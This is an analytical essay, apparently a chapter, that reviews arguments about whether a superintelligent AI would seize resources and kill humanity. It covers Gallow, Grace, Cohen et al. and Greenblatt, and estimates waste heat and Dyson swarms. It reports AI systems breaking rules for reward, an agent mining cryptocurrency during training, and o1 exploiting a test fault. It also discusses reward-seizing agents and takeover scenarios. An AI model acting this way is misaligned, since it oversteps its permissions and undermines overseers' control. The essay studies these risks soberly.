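Gallow accepts the assumption the theorists need, that an AI's desires are random, and still finds little reason to expect disaster. The paper imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about what she does as well as what results from it. For example, she might want to calculate pi and dislike spending time taking humanity apart for its atoms. In a single decision between any two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With *n* options, her chance of choosing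 any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, and that in many cases she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also leans towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, there is only a one in ten chance that the first is her favourite, so she will probably wait.

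This agrees with Turner and colleagues that agents tend to keep their options open. It's not clear, however, that getting rid of people would keep Sia's options open. People might threaten her survival, and she can't make any choices if she's dead. But other thinking agents also keep forcing her to make decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices.

An AI wouldn't necessarily protect even its own survival. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing could lead to many more choices, the tendency to favour options that lead to more choices favours playing. That tendency may also be too weak to matter. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is unlikely to say 500,000,000, even though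 they are more likely to say it than 456,034.

Gallow's results depend largely on how the model assigns probabilities to Sia's possible desires. In the model, learning how much Sia likes one future tells you nothing about how much she likes another. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, she is no more likely than before to enjoy one with a million and one. The goals that people give to machines, or that training produces, are usually more orderly. Many of them involve getting more of something or keeping it for longer, and resources help with both. Gallow's results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that nearly any possible goal leads to seeking resources than against the claim that many realistic goals do. Gallow concludes that we need more empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,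 also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the idea may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

The same kind of reasoning can favour cooperation. Sharadin points out that Kant, on one common interpretation, argued that beings with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. This applies to a superintelligence only if it would sometimes need our help.

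### Goals without maximising

Turner's agents and Gallow's Sia both choose whatever option best serves their goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI system could have goals without always choosing the option that best serves them. Grace accepts that a true maximiser would often want to control everything that could affect its goal. This can bring agents into conflict even when their goals don't look opposed. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both. But if there might not be enough energy to both paint everything and cut it into cubes, they are probably in conflict.

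However, a machine can push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls such machines pseudo-agents. Every real agent is one to some extent, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. A thermostat is near the least agent-like end of the range, and a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A thermostat near the other end would upgrade your house, buy research and build a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

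Grace thinks systems well short of the mining empire could do a great deal of useful work. A robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", could tidy a house reliably. But it wouldn't look for new and strange ways of tidying, and it wouldn't try to become a better tidier unless one of its rules led it to.

Omohundro expected that a system able to alter itself would remove its inconsistencies and so behave more like a maximiser. Grace replies that repairs don't always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal with oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency in how it treats oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures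 are rarer than successes, but isn't sure.

Commercial incentives favour goal-directed AI, because companies want systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it. But if a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal could destroy the world, weaker versions would presumably cause smaller problems for their owners first. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall well short of maximising, though they might still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than their owners.

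Some of this has dated. In one of the futures Grace sketched in 2022, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and Claude coordinated dozens of helpers for a day and a half in its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. But an agent can plan over long periods without being a maximiser. Grace also imagined AI systems that make strategic plans for Walmart and behave like someone trying to make it profitable, without wanting to turn the universe into Walmart. Claude's behaviour in that attempt looks more like theirs than like that of Minsky's machine. Nobody knows how strongly training pushes systems towards maximising, or how far they would have to go before they became dangerous.

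### Exactly one cup of tea

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a maximiser would be safe if its goal were small enough. The paper considers an idealised agent that has to learn what its goal is from what it observes. Suppose its developers send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. To the agent, this could mean that its goal is to make the world satisfactory, or that its goal is to receive the reward. Every reward it has received fits both explanations, and no observation can refute the second. The agent therefore has a reason to take control of the reward.

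An agent that plans far ahead would need to keep protecting its reward after taking control, because something like a power cut or an engineer might interrupt it later. Extra energy could always make an interruption a little less likely, so the agent would have reason to seek energy without limit even if its reward had a fixed maximum. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would, under two assumptions, outcompete us for natural resources and leave us without the energy to grow food. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would kill everyone.

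An order for exactly one cup of tea shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that an agent makes the tea and is then 99% sure that it has done so correctly. It might have misread the order, or miscounted the cups. Suppose also that each additional unit of resources it spends on checking halves the remaining chance of error:

| Units spent on checking | Chance of error | Gain from the last unit, in percentage points |
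|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.0625 |

An agent that is already at least 99% likely to succeed could gain at most one percentage point from all the resources in the universe. But more resources would always raise its chance slightly, so if it cares only about the probability of success and can get resources without giving anything up, it would keep acquiring them, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

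Small changes to what the agent wants can remove its reason to keep acquiring resources. If it considers acquiring each unit as bad as losing a tenth of a percentage point in its chance of success, it stops after three. If the order is for tea by four o'clock, and the agent doesn't care what anyone concludes afterwards, it has no reason to continue after four. Wanting to finish quickly can have a similar effect. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

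Developers could also ask for less certainty, though the wording matters. An agent whose goal is a success rate of *at least* 99% might stop after one cup and one check, but a plan that consumed the planet would also meet that goal. If the goal is 99% and no higher, the agent has no reason to prefer the bigger plan.

The risk of conflict can also deter an agent from taking more resources. If the agent is already 99.9% sure of getting its tea, it shouldn't seize a power station when there is a 1% chance that somebody will smash the cup in response. But this protects people only as long as they can fight back. A superintelligence that nobody could stop might take the power station at almost no risk.

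Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the agent cares about a long future and has little to lose by taking more. It also explains how a small task could lead to a large one. If the developers trained the agent by rewarding it for each correct cup of tea, it might want the reward to keep arriving rather than want the tea itself. A request for one cup could then lead it to try to guard that reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues consider several solutions, including making agents short-sighted, having them imitate people and making them averse to risk, and raise concerns about each. A system like Grace's tidying robot would avoid the problem differently, by following rules for making tea that have nothing to do with power stations.

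### What current systems do

Current AI systems sometimes use things without permission. Rendall and colleagues write that there is already evidence of AI systems trying to obtain reward by knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. They cite 2026 incident reports by OpenAI, the AI testing group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

If capable agents converged on taking whatever they could, more capable models should break rules against taking resources more often, unless their developers trained them not to. If a newer and more capable model broke those rules much less often than an older one, that would suggest that the tendency depends heavily on training, though the newer model might only be better at detecting tests. The number of violations also wouldn't tell us much about how much a model would take once it broke a rule. For example, an agent might break a rule by borrowing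 a file to finish a job, then seek nothing more.

The behaviour of ROME, an AI agent from a team affiliated with Alibaba, is closer to what Omohundro predicted. Its developers reported that it diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training. Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost anything. But we can't tell from a single incident how common the behaviour is, or what the agent would have done with the money. It may have worked out that money would help with its task, or it may have picked up a habit unrelated to the task, much as the other system came to collect keys it didn't need. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by giving an agent similar tasks in which extra money does or doesn't help. If it mined in both cases, habit would be the more likely explanation.

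Incidents like these give some support to Thorstad's second claim, that AI systems will pursue resources, at least on a small scale and some of the time, but much less to the third. Like Bostrom's pi calculator, an agent that planned to take everything would wait for a good opportunity, so an agent caught mining cryptocurrency seems more likely to have been poorly trained than to be starting a takeover. For the same reason, a clean record wouldn't show that a superintelligence would be safe.

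Developers could test whether AI systems stop using more resources once they have enough. They could give an agent a task like the cup of tea, offer it far more computing power than it needs, and measure how much it uses as they offer more. If its use levelled off once the task was done, and the same happened with more capable models, that would be evidence against the maximising that Cohen and colleagues assume. If its use kept rising with the offer, the case for premise 2, which now rests mainly on imaginary agents, would have evidence from real ones.

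## What a superintelligence would use, and how that could kill people

The third premise is that the resources people depend on are worth taking. Part of it comes down to arithmetic about power.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013, *Eternity in six hours*). Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of this, reflects roughly 30% and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷, based on the values for sunlight and reflectivity in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). The same paper puts human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2.1 × 10¹³ watts. So humanity uses about a six-thousandth of the power that Earth absorbs, and Earth absorbs about a three-billionth of what the Sun gives off.

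A superintelligence that wanted more power than people use now would need industrial expansion, meaning fast, self-reinforcing growth of factories, power plants and computers that AI builds and runs. This expansion could kill people as a by-product. Nuclear reactors on Earth would add heat, solar panels on the ground would take up land, and collectors in space could block sunlight. Which of these problems comes first depends largely on the source of the power.

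### Heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, whether it is making steel or calculating decimals of pi. A fusion reactor therefore warms the planet even though it emits no carbon dioxide. At present this effect is tiny. Human energy use averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while Balbi and Lingam put the extra heating from greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre.

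They estimate the warming by balancing the heat Earth receives against the heat it radiates away. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which leads to this formula:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvins or about 15 °C, and x is the extra heat as a share of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If x is 1%, the warming is 288 × 0.0025, or about 0.7 °C.

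The table uses the formula to show how soon energy use would reach several levels of extra heat, starting from 2022. It assumes all the energy comes from sources such as nuclear power, which add heat that Earth wouldn't otherwise receive.

| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 5 years | Years, doubling every 30 years |
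|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 6 | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| 9% | 6 °C | 9 | 9 | 45 | 270 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10 | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12 | 12 | 60 | 360 |
| 100% | 54 °C | 12.5 | 12.5 | 63 | 375 |

The three middle rows are danger thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research. Rapid warming of 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for placental mammals, including us. With around 42 °C of warming, Earth would start losing its water to space.

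The thirty-year column is close to business as usual. Energy use that grows 2.3% a year doubles about every thirty years. At that rate, it would exceed the Sun's output in 1,400 years, according to a calculation in Vinding's *The future of growth*. If energy use doubled every year instead, it would pass the Sun's output in about 44 years.

Errors in the other numbers matter much less than errors in the doubling time. If future machines somehow gave off only a tenth as much heat, that would allow about 3.3 more doublings, which would take a century at the slow rate but little more than three years at the fast one. The formula is also rough. It leaves out atmospheric changes that would probably add to the warming. It also gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans take time to heat up, so the dates in the one-year column are somewhat too early.

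A superintelligence in charge of all industry would have a reason to stop expanding or move into space at some point, because computers work better when they are cool. But it would be protecting its machines, which can tolerate far more heat than mammals can. If several AI systems were competing, restraint would be even harder, since any system that switched off its reactors would lose the power and still get most of the heat.

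Heat alone might not kill everyone at 12 °C, because people could move towards the poles or live in cooled buildings as long as they had electricity and food. It's hard to see how anyone would survive for long at 54 °C without the machines' help.

### Land and living matter

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add some warming because they are darker than the surface they cover. In the most extreme case that Balbi and Lingam consider, perfectly black and efficient panels cover the whole planet. They would supply about 8,000 times as much power as people use now and, by the formula above, warm Earth by about 27 °C.

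The land would run out much sooner. Suppose solar panels turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity and, generously, that air and clouds block none of it. Then panels covering about 0.06% of Earth's surface could supply all the energy people use today. If energy use doubled nine times, the panels would need 30% of the surface, which is slightly more than all the dry land. Covering the sea with floating panels as well would allow fewer than two more doublings.

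Farmland is flat and sunny, so it also suits solar plants. If panels replaced the crops, the people who eat from that land would lose their food. Bostrom was right that human bodies are physical resources too, but all of them together make up less than a trillionth of Earth's mass, and rock is easier to collect. An AI that cared only about materials would have much more reason to take the resources people need to survive than to take their bodies.

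*On Eating the Sun*, an essay posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, suggests that matter could be more of a constraint than power. The physical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy it contains, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore want mass to build computers from, and the Sun has most of the mass within four light-years. The essay predicts that machines will have converted at least half of the Sun within 10,000 years, whether one agent is in charge or many are competing. Earth matters mainly as a step towards this, since using it up would probably provide enough computing power to work out how to take the Sun apart. This is speculation about technology that nobody has. The essay also moves quickly from saying that the Sun's mass would be useful to concluding that an AI would take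 it, a step that Thorstad thinks needs separate support.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of how quickly machines could capture the Sun's power has nothing to do with hostile AI. Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know why we see no sign of aliens. They argue that a civilisation able to collect the Sun's whole output could send probes towards every galaxy within reach using about six hours' worth of it. To collect that output it would build a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They propose making the swarm out of Mercury, on these assumptions:

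- The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable power, after all losses, and beam it to Mercury.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about nine million joules per kilogram. The rest goes on processing the material, or goes to waste.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
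- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.

They also assume that machines can do all of this without human labour.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors provides about 3 billion watts of usable power. A tenth of that power can lift about 33 kilograms of material off Mercury each second. Five years of this provides enough material for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors, which can then lift 670 times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that repeating this cycle would use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

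The finished swarm has the same area as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Earth is outside that sphere, so it would go dark unless the builders left a gap for it, which they could do at little loss to themselves. The collectors reach their orbits five years after the material leaves the ground, so the last of them would arrive in about year 36. Because the growth is so steep, people on Earth would notice almost nothing for three decades and then lose nearly all their sunlight between about years 33 and 36. Crops would fail in the first dark season, and the surface would freeze. Anyone still alive would have to live permanently in a shelter with its own power and food.

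Dismantling Mercury would probably take longer than 31 years. Lifting the whole planet takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which on these assumptions is only a tenth of the energy that reaches it. If most of the rest turned into heat at the surface during those last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, which is more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface and too hot for any mining equipment to survive.

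However, a swarm doesn't need a whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect each mirror to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. The film alone would use about a thousandth of Mercury. The builders could also mine many asteroids at once, which would spread out the heat. So the calculation is decent evidence that a swarm could be built in decades or centuries rather than many thousands of years, but the exact date isn't reliable.

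### How fast industry could grow

Everything above depends on the doubling time, and nobody has measured it for a fully automated industry because none exists.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two totals are similar, they expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and probably a very rapid expansion of industry as well. They think mathematics and computer science could advance very fast, while research that depends on slow or expensive experiments would lag behind.

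Factories also need workers, which is why doubling the machines doesn't normally double output. Economists describe this with a number, α, where doubling the machines and changing nothing else multiplies output by 2^α. If α is 0.4, output rises by only 32%. In the simplest "AK" model, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* explains, α is 1, so output doubles whenever the machines do and growth can continue indefinitely. Robots that could do every job, including building more robots, would push α towards 1, because the machines would supply the labour too.

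Estimates of how quickly machines could copy themselves vary widely. Armstrong and Sandberg point to the acorn, in effect a solar-powered machine weighing about a gram that grows into a tree and makes more acorns. They also describe a detailed, deliberately conservative 1980 design for a self-copying space probe that would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel so slowly. An industry that doubled every 500 years would take 5,000 years to warm Earth by 12 °C.

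Critics doubt that more intelligence would speed up the physical world much. The essay *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* points out that electric motors, pumps and power lines already run at around 90% efficiency, which leaves even a superintelligence little to improve. One commenter called these examples cherry-picked. High efficiency also limits only how much each machine can be improved, not how many can be built, so a superintelligence could still build a trillion electric motors without improving their design.

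Shortages are a more serious obstacle. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) reviews the technical, economic, ecological and social limits on scaling up AI, and finds that its financial costs and its environmental and social harms are already rising. For all of industry to double every year, every essential part of it would have to double too, including the mines, chip factories and power lines. If a single part took ten years to double, it would hold back the rest until somebody found a way around it.

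The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues more generally that all growth ends, and that the faster it is, the sooner it ends. The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* discusses his argument and adds that growth can seem to have ended when it hasn't. Oil production seemed to peak in the 1970s, until horizontal drilling and fracking started a new rise. Smil is surely right that no industry will keep doubling forever, but ten doublings are enough for 12 °C of warming, and growth could end because the planet gets too hot.

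The doubling time seems more likely to fall somewhere between one year and thirty than at either extreme, though the evidence is thin. A doubling time of one year would require almost everything to go right for the machines, and thirty years would mean that AI had hardly sped industry up at all. If the doubling time were five years, someone born at the start of the expansion would be 50 when the warming reached 12 °C.

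### Species that people didn't mean to kill

People usually drive other species extinct without meaning to, mainly by destroying their habitat. They clear a forest for soy or drain a marsh for houses, and the animals that lived there have nowhere else to go. According to an opinion article from Resilience, resource extraction and waste dumping overwhelm ecosystems. A superintelligence could do both, by taking farmland for solar plants and releasing waste heat.

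But the species that die out this way tend to live in one small area or eat only a few things. People live on every continent, eat almost anything and can build their own habitat. That makes us more like rats, which have thrived as humans expanded, than pandas. Unlike pandas, people would also notice what was happening and try to stop it.

In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. People need breathable air, crops and tolerable temperatures, so they can't ruin the whole planet for other mammals without ruining it for themselves. As a result, many species still have a refuge on mountains and in other places that nobody wanted. Machines don't need breathable air or crops, and if they heated the planet or blocked the Sun, mountains would no longer be a refuge.

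### Would abundance end scarcity?

Many people hope that powerful AI will produce so much that there will be little left to fight over. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce enough to give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy", but they also expect races to grab resources in space.

The philosopher Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that conflicts of interest would survive the arrival of powerful AI, as would people's incentives to misuse it. The paper, summarised on PhilPeople, draws on the economist Fred Hirsch's work on the limits to growth. Some goods are scarce because nobody can make much more of them, such as pristine nature, housing in city centres, attractive jobs and high status. People would still compete for these even if everyone became ten times richer.

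This is a good reply to the hope, but it concerns conflicts between people. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about status or the harbour, though it would still want more resources, however many there were.

The machines could also overheat the Earth long before they had abundant energy from the Sun. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from today's level to match the Sun's whole output, but only ten doublings would warm the Earth by 12 °C if industry stayed on Earth and ran on nuclear power. At that point large parts of the Earth would be too hot for people, and the machines would be using less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's power.

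## Whether it would pay the small cost of sparing people

A superintelligence that collected the Sun's whole output could let Earth keep its sunlight and lose less than a billionth of that energy. Even if it wanted more resources and Earth's were worth taking, it might leave them alone because it would give up so little by sparing people. Premise 4 concerns both whether it would do so and whether it would rather trade.

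### What sparing people would cost

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. To let that light through, a Dyson swarm would need a gap that moves with Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun every 88 days, so they would keep passing through Earth's light. They could steer around it, but then each would need an engine. Alternatively, the builders could leave a strip empty all the way around the swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit. A strip as wide as Earth appears from the Sun would let through about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times as much as Earth intercepts.

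That figure is calculated as if the Sun were a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and we get light from every part of its face. To let all that light past a shell at Mercury's distance, the strip would have to cover about 0.7% of the shell, though a second layer of collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth.

A gap for sunlight wouldn't be enough on its own. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook Earth unless the builders aimed it carefully. If the shell radiated all the energy it absorbed evenly in every direction, Earth would get about as much heat from it as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that would warm Earth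 by about 54 °C. Without a gap, the same heat might stop the planet freezing, but crops can't grow on infrared. Yudkowsky and Soares think the builders could probably preserve Earth, but only if they made an effort.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that the main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, would be delay. The AI would start on Earth, and the fastest way to expand into space might ruin the planet. Delay matters to an AI that wants to spread to other galaxies because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. A probe launched today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by roughly a light-year every year. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and a month's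 delay about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| An empty strip, treating the Sun as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | The shell's area |
| An empty strip for the Sun's whole face | 7 × 10⁻³ | The shell's area |
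| 800 billion watts, enough to run 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| One month | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | The reachable universe |

The figures differ so much partly because they are shares of different things. An AI that meant to stay in the solar system would care most about the strip. One that meant to colonise other galaxies would care little about the strip, because the Sun is a tiny part of what it expects to own, but it might care about the month.

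### Seventy-seven dollars

In 2024 some enthusiasts for rapid AI development were arguing that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing Earth's sunlight to a small part of a billionaire's fortune. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and Earth's share of the Sun's light is the same fraction as $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. He could buy about 2.2 billion things at that price, but there are far more things he could buy, so he needs a reason to spend the money on you. In the supplement to their later book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house at negligible expense, but you almost certainly don't.

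But Arnault does give money away. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. It would therefore have been correct to guess that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends money on goals he cares about, so his generosity helps you only if helping you is one of those goals.

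Another commenter objected that people would be asking to keep something they already had, not asking for a present. This objection seems better to me, because a billionaire who won't send you $77 probably won't steal $77 from you either, even if nobody would find out. But that restraint comes from his values, and Yudkowsky's point is that you can't infer such values from the size of a fortune. He presents the comparison as a reply to one bad argument, and it successfully answers that argument.

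Yudkowsky's argument also requires that at least one superintelligence would bother to collect the last sliver of sunlight. He cites OpenAI's model o1, which in a 2024 security test had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second fault in the test's set-up, and used it to start the program and read out the secret text. Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to produce this kind of persistence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, gave the counterexample of HexHex, an AI that plays the board game Hex. HexHex stops hurrying once it is sure of winning, because its developers rewarded it only for winning. The two examples are compatible, since o1 hadn't yet reached its goal and HexHex effectively had. An AI whose goals always left something more to gain would, like o1,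 always have a reason to keep going.

### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people wouldn't spare them, partly because living things contain energy it could use. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. Being useful wouldn't protect people for long. We keep cows because we can't yet turn their parts into anything we'd find more useful than a cow, and when cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply. The horses that remain are mostly there because somebody likes them, and people would need a superintelligence to like them in the same way.

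Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them forever to stop them from building a rival. Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written on AI risk, disagreed in the comments. He argued that the AI could easily run several superintelligent guards for every person, because the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the energy in living things is negligible and that the delay from protecting the human habitat is probably closer to a month than a year. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a very weak preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and Christiano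 thinks most societies would spend more on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He can see lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI would care a little about people to 50%, but not to 10%.

The participants in this exchange are partly arguing about different things. Soares was writing about an AI that was completely indifferent, and complained in the comments that people kept answering a different argument. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with full power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them all. Soares also claims in the essay, without defending it at length, that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

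In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care slightly about people and still treat them badly. An AI with a slight wish for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them instead. They add that the AI's other preferences would interfere, just as many conservationists want to preserve nature but would gladly edit out the mosquitoes that kill children.

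In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt answered a similar objection by imagining that humans met aliens who only wanted to keep living on their own planet. He doubts that we would do anything to them that they considered as bad as death. Someone replied with a harder case, a civilisation that wants to build a paperclip maximiser and have everyone, including children, turned into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop that civilisation by force.

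The paperclip civilisation example shows that people don't always respect what others want, but there they would be interfering to keep the children alive. Several of Yudkowsky and Soares's other examples also leave people alive, if badly off, so they are better arguments against expecting a good life under a slightly caring AI than against expecting to survive. The evidence on survival is mostly that humans care a little about weaker creatures, though nobody designed them to. Training on human writing might give an AI some of that care. But one intelligent species is very little evidence, so it would be rash to put the chance that an AI would spare people near zero or one.

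### A share or a price

Caring slightly about something can mean giving it a small share of one's resources, or valuing it much less than the alternatives, in which case it may get nothing. One commenter on Greenblatt's post values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and he buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples.

Suppose an AI gives one point to each living person and 1,000 points to each star it gets to use. Eight billion people are worth 8 billion points, so it would give up the Sun to spare them, and almost 8 million other stars. But if sparing them meant a delay that made it miss out on one galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would lose 100 trillion points. It would therefore kill everyone, even though the galaxy might be only a billionth of what it expected to own.

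An AI that set aside a billionth of its wealth for people, however rich it became, would accept the same delay. Greenblatt has this kind of caring in mind, and thinks it quite natural. He points out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics reply that humans behave this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have this limitation.

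They are right that Greenblatt's argument needs the AI to care in a particular way, which makes his case harder than "it's so cheap" suggests. But most people would refuse to kill for a galaxy even after somebody had carefully explained how big a galaxy is, so I don't think poor arithmetic explains their refusal. They think of killing as something they mustn't do, rather than something to weigh against a gain. Nobody knows whether an AI would have a rule like that, or would keep it as it became more capable.

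### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and estimates what happens to the people alive at the time. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but they are useful because they show which guesses matter.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive.
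2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or roughly 70%, in which the motive exists and works.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which brings the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%.

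In the remaining 25% a large share of humanity dies, and in 15% everyone does. Greenblatt then adds two other causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people on average |

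The last 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion spares somebody, so it adds about 4 points. The total is 15 + 4 + 4 = 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 points, so about half of the people alive at the takeover die in expectation. This is an average over very different futures, so half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely death toll.

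Extinction here means that everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their brains scanned and run on a computer. Anyone who thinks a scan is only a copy should put the chance of extinction higher.

The result depends most on the first step, the chance that the AI cares even slightly. One reader couldn't put that chance above 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% in the same calculation gives about an 87% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt also became less optimistic, and later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't make this kind of calculation, but they call it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies.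 They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, and who might survive but couldn't count on it.

### When slight concern isn't enough

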